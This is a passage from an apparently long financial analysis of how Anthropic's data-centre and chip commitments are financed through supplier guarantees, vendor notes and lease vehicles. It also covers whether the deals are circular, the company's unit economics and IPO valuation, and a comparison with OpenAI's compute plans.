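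At Lake Mariner, for example, TeraWulf's project companies own the buildings and borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is delivered, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and related services. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination sum that goes towards the debt. In return for this promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

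Google's support begins only when the lease starts. Until then, lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to fund completion, which may explain part of the 7.75% interest rate.

Fluidstack is a weak point in this financing. It rents from all five landlords and relies on income from Anthropic to pay them. At Abernathy and Meridian Arc, which carry 46% of the debt, it is also part of the joint venture behind the project. If Fluidstack failed while Anthropic was healthy, Google or Anthropic would have good reason to keep the buildings running. If Anthropic failed, Fluidstack would lose the income it needs for the rent, and the lenders would turn to Google for payment.

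### What Broadcom, Google and Amazon offer Anthropic directly

Suppliers also finance Anthropic itself. The contracts attached to its S-1 describe money from Broadcom, Google and Amazon on very different terms.

Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its Broadcom rent in notes, or IOUs, but it can never draw the money as cash, Rijo reports. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Anthropic does not pay this interest as it falls due. It adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so later interest is charged on a larger sum. After five years, a $1 billion note at 9% would have grown to

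$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion.

At 13% it would have grown to $1.90 billion.

This financing is expensive, since even the B investors in the chip deal, who had no support from Broadcom, accepted 8.5%. Broadcom's notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, a right for which investors normally accept lower interest. In exchange, Anthropic can postpone its rent. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report of October 2026, says that the notes could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease for TPU capacity. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its public offering, and it may need fewer once it has the cash from that offering.

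The arrangement also offers little protection in a crisis. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. It warned investors that certain defaults could limit its right to pay with notes and make much of its lease debt due at once. Missing one quarter's rent could therefore leave Anthropic owing several years' rent immediately.

Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), Google could also buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the offering price, and any purchase would reduce the amount it must provide under a separate financing facility. Forlini lists $20 billion of potential financing from Google, which would match Rijo's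 figure if Forlini's total leaves out the share option.

Revenue targets protect Google from funding a failing customer. Under them, Anthropic would receive money when its sales are strong but might not when they are weak, although its minimum payments to Google's cloud business stay the same. Amazon's terms suit Anthropic better in this respect. Cape Fear Advisors describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can borrow at about the time its bills arrive. The facility expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, years before its cloud contract with Amazon ends in 2036.

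EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that Amazon had invested $18 billion by October. Amazon provided $8.0 billion of that between 2023 and 2025 as notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion, about 19 times what Amazon paid for them. The seven suppliers that bought shares at the offering had promised a fixed number of dollars, so when the price was set above the expected range, they received fewer shares, while Amazon's holding became more valuable.

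These arrangements don't give the suppliers control in the usual way. Amazon's contract caps its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of normally non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. A supplier can still put pressure on Anthropic through prices, delivery dates and the conditions on its loans. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's several roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing.

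### Are these deals circular?

Critics object that the suppliers are paying for their own sales. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends the money on the chip company's products. The chip company reports $10 billion of revenue and the start-up says investors are eager to fund it, although no outside customer has paid either of them. In effect, the chip company has swapped chips for shares, and whether that was a good sale depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

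Such a deal inflates apparent demand if the start-up would not have bought the chips with other funding and its customers never spend enough to justify them. Other companies may make the problem worse by treating the reported revenue as a sign of demand and building more factories and data centres.

The same deal can be ordinary vendor finance. Car makers have lending arms, and makers of aircraft engines often help airlines pay for the engines. The demand for cars is still real, because drivers repay the loans out of wages that don't come from the car maker. The test of real demand is whether money from outside the circle eventually covers the purchase.

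One rough test is to compare what each supplier might provide with what Anthropic owes it:

| Supplier | Money it has provided or may provide | What Anthropic owes it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more | at least $110.0 billion | 30% |
| Google | up to $30 billion | at least $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Broadcom | up to $42 billion | $161.2 billion | 26% |

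The table leaves out Google's earlier investments, which were small by comparison, and any shares bought at the public offering beyond Google's option. Even so, Anthropic would have to find roughly 70% or more of the money elsewhere, which is too much for the deals to be a closed loop. But the table also leaves out guarantees. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt used to buy the chips for Anthropic, so outside lenders are much less independent of the supplier than the amount they lend suggests.

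Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that the demand is real. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, far more than its suppliers could plausibly have funded by buying Claude for themselves. Some doubt remains about where the revenue comes from. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, warned that Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest investors and the largest counterparties for its revenue. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon sell Claude to their own customers, brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Most of those customers are presumably independent businesses, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Claude themselves, and sales to them are weaker evidence of outside demand.

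The sums have also made some financiers uneasy. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thought Broadcom had been forced to use its own balance sheet to support chip sales because Nvidia was doing so. If he is right, suppliers are competing partly by taking on risk for their customers, which tends to make credit too easy.

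In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that the AI boom might end in a bust like that of the dot-com companies, but that a systemic financial crisis was unlikely because the boom was not financed by debt. The Bank of England was more worried about debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* that December cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years, about half of it financed externally, mostly through borrowing, and warned that losses on those loans could threaten financial stability if asset prices fell. The rating agency Moody's had already pointed out the risk in the software company Oracle's reliance on a few AI companies for $300 billion of contracts.

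Gourinchas's reassurance is less convincing now, because lenders share a risk that he had said fell mainly on shareholders. The two chip vehicles alone can borrow $97.5 billion against Anthropic's rent. That is small relative to the world's credit markets, so it doesn't make a systemic crisis likely.

Anthropic and its partners reply that the demand exists. When it announced the Google and Broadcom capacity in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the deal part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and pointed to rapid growth in its customer base. Amodei had defended supplier investment in principle at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025, but accepted that a company could overextend itself by making too many such deals. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the $63 billion transaction proved that capital was available for the growth in AI computing. The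 transaction does show that lenders will provide the money when Broadcom shares the risk, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so otherwise.

### Who loses if Anthropic cannot pay?

If Anthropic failed, its shareholders would lose first, including the suppliers that own shares. Amazon would have the largest paper loss among the suppliers, though it invested far less cash than its stake is now worth. The losses after that would depend heavily on why Anthropic failed.

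If customers left Anthropic for OpenAI but kept buying AI, the computers would still be useful. Google could run its own models on the TPUs, or Broadcom could find another tenant for the racks. Amazon and Microsoft would lose a large customer but could rent their chips to others. Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver, so much of the $276.2 billion in minimums would be lost future sales rather than money already spent. The lenders might lose little, and the B investors could lose nothing.

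A general fall in demand for AI would be far worse, because other developers would also have spare chips and the racks would sell for little when Broadcom had to arrange a sale. The A investors would then call on Broadcom's guarantee. If the second vehicle has the same proportion of supported debt as the first, Broadcom's guarantees could reach about $84 billion, or two years of its cash from operations at the spring 2026 rate. Broadcom would also hold any notes that Anthropic had issued instead of paying rent, worth up to $42 billion before interest.

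If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would have less money to meet these promises, because Anthropic is such a large customer. Financiers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is weakest when the lenders need it. The bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027, James reported in Tom's Hardware. That is more than a third of the roughly $115 billion in AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its fiscal year 2027. Broadcom wrote in its own filing that use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic’s continued commercial success", as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

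Google would also have to pay rent or settle part of the debt at the data centres it has guaranteed. Its advertising business makes it a safer guarantor than Broadcom. The developers could still lose money, because Google's guarantees are limited and do not cover buildings that are unfinished when the money stops. Any remaining losses would fall on the banks, insurers and funds that made the loans, and through them on savers who have never bought an AI company's shares.

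### Can the borrowing keep growing?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was small, and the same financing structure worked at five construction sites. Epoch AI published its study in August, and the $63 billion deal that followed in October supports its conclusion.

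But the case is weaker evidence of lenders' confidence in Anthropic than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI emphasizes that investors assembled much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Broadcom dates its arrangement for the chip deal, which accounts for about 69% of the debt in the study, to 8 June. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue had already passed $47 billion, more than five times its level at the end of 2025, so the deal's lenders could see most of that growth before they finally committed. They also took little direct risk on Anthropic. Only the $4.5 billion B tranche, 9% of the debt in the study, clearly has no supplier backing it.

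Broadcom's capacity to guarantee debt might limit how far this financing can grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for AI developers, including OpenAI, through 2028. At the first deal's price of at most $34.5 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, it would be guaranteeing about $580 billion, less whatever the developers had repaid by then. Broadcom generates about $42 billion of cash a year. Even if its AI chip revenue doubles to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, as it expects, lenders could hardly treat such a large guarantee as safe.

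Lenders would then have to take more of the risk themselves. The extra interest could be manageable. In the earlier example, raising the rate from 5.75% to 8.5% increases the yearly rent on $10 billion of chips from $2.36 billion to $2.54 billion, or less than 8%. It would be harder to find enough investors willing to accept the risk at that rate, since 8.5% was the rate on a $4.5 billion slice, not on hundreds of billions.

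Epoch AI is probably right about the next year or so, because lenders have already committed much of the money for it. It also expects later deals to become larger and cheaper as the first ones perform well. That depends on Anthropic paying its rent on time, which it can afford only if it grows quickly. A good payment record would attract more lenders, but if sales disappointed, lenders could withdraw from new deals at the same time, long before Anthropic missed a payment on the old ones.

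## How the spending is justified to investors

Most lenders behind Anthropic's chip deals can turn to Broadcom or Google if the rent isn't paid. Shareholders have no such guarantor, so they need reasons to believe the computers will earn more than they cost. The arguments offered to them are that each model makes a profit, revenue has grown faster than the cost of compute, business customers keep buying more, and Anthropic has beaten its own forecasts.

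### Does each model pay for itself?

Amodei told Patel that a developer can lose money every year even if every one of its models makes a profit. In his example, a model that costs $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs another $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. In the year the model earns that revenue, the company also spends $10 billion training a successor, so its accounts show a loss of $7 billion. On this view, the loss comes from investing in a larger product, not from selling the current one below cost.

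The size of the loss depends on how fast training costs rise. If the next model costs g times as much as the last one, then

profit for the year = $4 billion − $1 billion − g × $1 billion = (3 − g) × $1 billion.

The company loses $7 billion when g is 10, breaks even when it is 3 and earns $2 billion when it is 1. Amodei says compute is growing about threefold a year, a rate at which the company would break even by his numbers. He expects that growth to level off because the economy can't keep up with it. He thinks the economy might grow by 10–20% a year even with AI.

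Patel objected that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin, because it would no longer have the best model. If so, the successor is a running cost of the business, and a model may not sell for long enough to repay its own training. Suppose the $4 billion arrives evenly over twelve months, so that the model earns $250 million a month after serving costs. The right-hand column adds an invented $2 billion for experiments, failed runs and researchers' pay:

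| Months on sale | Profit, counting only the final training run | Profit, counting all development |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$0.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 4 | zero | −$2.0 billion |
| 6 | $0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| 12 | $2.0 billion | zero |

Amodei's conclusion therefore holds only if a model sells for a long time or its costs are defined narrowly. Models are replaced quickly, however. Anthropic's top Opus model went from version 4.8 in early June 2026 to version 5 and then 5.5 by the autumn. But successive versions may share much of their development, and if they do, the cost should be spread across them.

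Anthropic does not publish profit by model, but its totals allow a rough check. It spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra. Fourth-quarter spending was about $3.0 billion, calculated from a ratio in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which brings the year's total to about $7.4 billion. In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion, and serving them cost $2.4 billion. The difference, $13.9 billion, is nearly twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

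This supports Amodei's claim for the models of that period. The check is generous because it leaves out salaries and Anthropic developed some of those models partly with 2026 compute. The result also depends on very rapid growth: if sales had stayed at their late-2025 level, six months of sales would have covered less than half of the 2025 bill.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Dividing total revenue by total compute avoids having to decide which costs belong to which model. Anthropic calls this ratio "compute efficiency". It counts compute for research as well as for customers. Sacra gives the third-quarter figures, and the first-quarter cost below comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total:

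| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | about $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The changes between quarters vary much more than the averages. Revenue grew by $3.15 for each extra dollar spent on compute from the first quarter to the second, but by only $1.25 from the second to the third.

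In June 2026, Rolfes called the third quarter the real test of Anthropic's profitability, because Anthropic would then start paying SpaceX the full price for its data centres. Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. However, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute could explain the whole increase. Without the 50% premium assumed earlier for that compute, the figure would have stayed at about 48 cents. The true premium is unknown, and so is how much of the increase will disappear when cheaper capacity arrives.

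Press reports of the first-half costs do not match these totals. Kahn reported $2.4 billion for serving customers and another $9.7 billion of "computing and infrastructure costs" for research, for a total of $12.1 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that Anthropic's entire compute expense for the half-year was $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion went to compute, about $6.5 billion of compute was left for research and other uses, and at least $3.2 billion of the research budget went to something other than compute.

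The same figures give a gross margin of 85%, meaning Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. Palazzolo presented this as an answer to doubters in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin refutes the idea that Anthropic sells its answers for less than they cost to produce, but it doesn't show whether sales cover research, which took far more compute than serving customers did.

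A high margin also leaves room for price cuts. If Anthropic lowered its prices by 30%, customers would have to use 43% more to keep revenue level, and at first-half costs, serving the extra usage would cost only about six cents per dollar of revenue. If usage stayed the same, a cut of about 42% would bring third-quarter revenue down to the cost of compute alone. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) adds that a price list doesn't show whether a cheaper model is more efficient or subsidized. Either way, Anthropic is under pressure to match the price.

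### Growing customers, short contracts

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers that spent $1 million a year ago now spends about $9 million. Rolfes had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers and compares the same two quarters, those who were already customers a year earlier now account for nearly 75% of revenue, and new ones for the rest. Existing customers' spending can't keep growing ninefold for long, since this increase started from the small sums they spent while trying Claude out.

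The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. This increase overlaps with the retention figure, because an existing customer that spent $12,000 a year crosses the $100,000 line if its spending grows ninefold.

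Revenue has become less dependent on a few buyers. According to Sacra, the five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Fully enforcing these rules could therefore cost it around $2 billion in sales over nine months.

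Most of this growth came from pay-as-you-go customers, who can cut their spending as quickly as they raised it. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases. That was 28% more than the $10.8 billion in June, but revenue grew faster. Anthropic owed about $70 billion for the following twelve months alone, so the contracts covered at most 20% of what was due.

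If Anthropic's five largest customers moved half their spending to a rival, the company would lose about $7 billion a year in revenue at the third-quarter pace, but its minimum payments would not fall. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Accounts differ on how easily customers would leave Anthropic. Rolfes argued that leads on benchmark tests fade within six to twelve months, but that Claude Code is so deeply built into customers' software and compliance systems that it is hard to replace. Sacra found that many companies buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. It cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Both accounts can be right about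 different customers. But a company that already uses both suppliers can spend less on Claude without cancelling anything, and a gradual shift of that kind affects Anthropic's ability to pay its bills as much as a cancellation does.

### How run-rate revenue works

Headlines about Anthropic's growth usually give its run-rate revenue. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who learned the formula from a person familiar with it:

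run-rate revenue = 13 × usage sales of the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscriptions.

The run rate is calculated by multiplying the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, because thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and adding the month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. If customers bought $4 billion of usage in the last 28 days and subscribers paid $1 billion in the month, the run rate is $52 billion plus $12 billion, or $64 billion.

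The run rate describes recent sales reasonably well, but it is easy to mistake for a year's revenue. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Actual revenue in the twelve months to the end of September was $35.3 billion. The multiplication also magnifies brief surges, since one unusual $100 million purchase adds $1.3 billion to the run rate for four weeks.

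The way Anthropic counts resold revenue may also make its run-rate and actual revenue look large beside other companies'. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts everything the end customer pays, according to Rolfes and to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Some competitors count only what is left after the reseller's share. Resellers brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If they kept a fifth of those sales, a figure chosen only for illustration, subtracting their share would lower revenue for that half by about 10% and revenue per dollar of compute from $1.82 to about $1.65, without changing profit.

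### Forecasts and results

Forecasts of money are at least easier to check than the promise in the 2023 pitch deck of a model "ten times" as capable. The forecasts that reached the public before the listing were mostly too low:

| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable from 2028 | Anthropic, by February 2026 | operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss |
| Positive cash flow by 2027–2028 | Anthropic, by June 2026 | $6.6 billion from operations in the first nine months of 2026 |
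| $559 million profit before stock pay, second quarter | Anthropic | about $2.2 billion |
| 56 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, second quarter | Anthropic | 48 cents |
| $35–44 billion of revenue in 2026 | Rolfes, June 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months |

The profit in the third row comes from the 19% adjusted operating margin that Nolan reports. This measure excludes stock-based pay, as, according to Rolfes, Anthropic's projection did. For the last row, revenue for the year will reach about $50 billion even if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

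This record should make investors more willing to believe Anthropic's near-term revenue forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of good planning. Amodei himself has said that an unexpected profit is a sign that a company bought too little compute. A company that is about to sell shares also has an incentive to set targets it can beat. The main limitation is that these forecasts cover a period of rapid growth, so they don't show whether Anthropic could foresee a slowdown, when fixed commitments would hurt it most.

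### What the valuation presupposes

Rolfes worked out how much Anthropic would have to earn to justify its valuation of $965 billion in May 2026. The method starts from free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid its running costs and bought its equipment. Rolfes assumed that shareholders want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. With F as the free cash flow in 2030, the company today is worth roughly

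F × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 1.12⁴.

The middle step values all the cash that will arrive after 2030, and the last step discounts that value for the four-year wait. A valuation of $965 billion requires F, the free cash flow in 2030, to be about $133 billion, which is within Rolfes's range of $120–135 billion. To reach that range while keeping 30–35% of its revenue as free cash, Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030.

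Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, above the planned range of $70–78. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) put the company's valuation at about $1.5 trillion, including all the shares that employees and others have rights to receive. That was less than the $1.8–2.0 trillion that Tully had said investors expected in October.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed there, as the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The following week they dropped as low as $73.85. They recovered to around $92 on 27 November, during a general rally (BriefTea, *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price*). On 30 November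 they closed above $100 for the first time (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

Scaling up Rolfes's result shows roughly what each price requires:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Valuation | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Series H | – | $965 billion | $345–450 billion |
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $540–700 billion |
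| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | $720–940 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion | $630–820 billion |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | $480–620 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion | $690–900 billion |

Anthropic's valuation rose roughly in line with its sales between May and the offer. Rolfes calculated that revenue would have to grow by 62–73% a year from a run rate of $50 billion to justify May's $965 billion valuation. Justifying the offer price would require growth of 61–72% a year from October's run rate of $80 billion, and justifying the closing price on 30 November would require 71–83%.

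Share prices this volatile are weak evidence about 2030. Between the low and the close on 30 November, the valuation rose by about $600 billion, although Anthropic's latest quarterly results were already weeks old. Relatively few shares were trading because the public offering covered only about 5% of the company. Insiders agreed not to sell for a set period after the listing, and more shares will reach the market when these lock-ups expire. On 2 December, Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, named insider sales and the lock-up expiries as the main risks to the price. Analysts at Wedbush and Canaccord Genuity were more optimistic, with price targets of $120 and $135.

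### The case against the price

The strongest sceptical argument is that Anthropic is a good business but is overvalued. Tully praised its margins, cash flow and customer growth, but doubted that any reasonable projection of sales and profitability could support a valuation near $2 trillion. Anthropic will incur most of its costs even if sales fall short.

In Rolfes's calculation, revenue has to grow at least about sevenfold in four years, which no software company has done from such a large base, and margins have to widen over the same period. Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was about 21% of revenue, well below the 30–35% used in the calculation. Even Rolfes's most favourable scenario, with higher margins and 2030 revenue of $400–500 billion, gave a value of $1.15–1.65 trillion. The offer price was within that range, and the closing price on 30 November was above it.

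Justifying the valuation would also take much more compute than Anthropic has ordered. At the second quarter's $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, annual revenue of $540–700 billion would require about $260–340 billion of compute a year. Existing contracts average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. Investors who think the shares are fairly priced should therefore expect Anthropic to more than double its commitments or its revenue per dollar of compute.

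Mowshowitz answers the claim that Anthropic is burning money by pointing out that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Of its $104.0 billion net loss over nine months, $94.3 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into a fixed number of shares. If a $1 billion note converts into shares now worth $10 billion, Anthropic records a $9 billion loss, though no cash has left the company. The loss is still real for the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company after the notes convert.

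This reply refutes the claim that Anthropic has wasted its investors' money, but it covers only past spending. Anthropic still has most of the money because it rents its computers and most of the rent is not yet due. Its compute cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its obligations for the next twelve months are nearly four times that.

The cash makes an early collapse unlikely. Even before the public offering, Anthropic's $146.6 billion would have met its purchase and lease obligations for more than a year and a half with no sales. The sceptics have a much stronger case against the share price than against Anthropic's ability to pay its bills. In Rolfes's pessimistic scenario, revenue reaches $150–200 billion in 2030. That would cover the average compute bill of $117 billion, before salaries and other costs, but Rolfes values the company in that scenario at only $180–290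 billion, or about $10–16 a share.

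## Anthropic and OpenAI compared

OpenAI committed to very large compute purchases earlier than Anthropic did. By late 2025 it had announced commitments of about $1.4 trillion, in a year when its revenue was $13.1 billion and it used up $8 billion of cash, according to Futurism. The two companies sell similar products, so their 2026 results are the closest thing to a test of whether the developer with more compute does better.

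### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI announced most of its large deals in 2025. In September, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank added five American sites to Stargate, their joint data centre project, which they planned to expand to 10 gigawatts and $500 billion. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn described the plan in 杨's *报道：OpenAI年化经常性收入逼近700亿美元，甲骨文股价一度涨超8%*. In October, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure service as part of a corporate restructuring. That year it also announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* put the year's partnerships, including Oracle's, at more than 30 gigawatts, though much about them remained unclear.

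OpenAI's total has since moved in both directions:

| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | announced commitments |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | target for compute spending by 2030 |
| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | projected compute spending by 2030 |
| July 2026, presentation | $856 billion | computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
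| November 2026 | $730.4 billion | signed contracts that AIStockWire could list |
| December 2026 | about $750 billion | compute commitments to the end of 2029 |

On paper, OpenAI cut its planned compute spending by 57% in February, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, and by July it had raised the figure by 43% to $856 billion. The real changes may have been smaller. The $1.4 trillion may include spending after 2030, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the July presentation counted infrastructure, which the February target may have left out. By any measure, the plans rose in July. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, writes that OpenAI wanted to give its models an edge while developers were competing hard for computing power.

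OpenAI's July presentation, prepared for a computing deal, forecast that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. It also forecast that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over those five years. In May, OpenAI had forecast a shortfall of about $305 billion. Stan explains that the shortfall could shrink while the compute bill grew because partners finance much of the construction. If revenue grew at a steady rate between the 2026 and 2030 forecasts, it would total about $760 billion, almost $100 billion less than the compute bill, which doesn't include salaries.

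It is unclear how much of this OpenAI must pay. AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of its contracts, because OpenAI has not made a public filing and its suppliers have not disclosed the terms. That sum consists of $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Azure and $138 billion for Amazon. The other $42.4 billion, for the cloud company CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras, is partly cancellable. These five suppliers account for the whole $730.4 billion, so it excludes the announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. The listed contracts cover only about half of the $1.4 trillion.

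Suppliers can also fail to deliver. 杨 cites a Reuters report that Oracle might delay or abandon one data centre meant for OpenAI, a project with about $20 billion of financing. OpenAI would then presumably owe less but also have less compute.

### The memo to investors

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, published its figures:

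| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic, by OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | – |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | – | 3–4 GW |
| 2027 | – | 7–8 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW planned | – |

OpenAI told investors that its lead was growing and that compute now limited what a developer could sell. It said it had identified more than 8 of the 30 gigawatts. A person familiar with its plans told Kim that OpenAI could see where another 14 would come from, which left about 8 without a known source.

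The plan is at least consistent with the July budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending grew by about 65% a year, it would total $856 billion over five years and reach about $366 billion in 2030. At Amodei's price of $10–15 billion a gigawatt, $366 billion would pay for 24 to 37 gigawatts. It would also slightly exceed the $350 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2030.

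OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look short of compute, since both companies were preparing to sell shares (Quartz, 2026). Independent estimates nevertheless support the memo's account of 2025. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and judged that Anthropic had significantly less.

The claim of a growing lead is weaker. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023 and OpenAI's about threefold. If capacity grew at those rates from the memo's 2025 figures, both companies would have about 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Anthropic probably has less, because it paid high prices for short-term capacity. But OpenAI made its estimate of 3 to 4 gigawatts before Anthropic agreed in May to rent capacity from SpaceX,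 so that estimate may be too low.

### Does Anthropic get more from each unit?

Anthropic argued to investors that it needed less compute than OpenAI for the same growth. The Information reported that OpenAI had projected spending about $235 billion to train and run its models through 2028, while Anthropic planned to spend less than a third of that even in its optimistic forecast. The two companies expected similar revenue growth.

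Anthropic did not keep to that plan, so the projection is a poor guide to how frugal it is now. The planned maximum was a third of $235 billion, or about $78 billion. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, and obligations of $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, fall due in the following twelve months. It will therefore have passed the maximum by about September 2027, more than a year before the forecast period ends.

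Still, the prediction that Anthropic would earn more per dollar of compute was right. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $1.77 per dollar of compute. OpenAI's revenue for the year will be about $35 billion if the fourth quarter matches its recent pace, or 70 cents per dollar of its $50 billion compute budget. If OpenAI counted sales through partners at full price, as Anthropic does, its figure would be about 98 cents at most. On either basis, Anthropic earned roughly twice as much per dollar.

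This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude runs more efficiently, because OpenAI also pays to serve hundreds of millions of free ChatGPT users. Suppose two developers have identical models and chips, and each earns $3 per dollar of serving compute when customers pay. If one gives half its answers away, its revenue per dollar falls to $1.50, even though its models run just as efficiently. Free users may later subscribe or attract advertisers, so part of the spending on them resembles marketing.

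### The dispute over prudence

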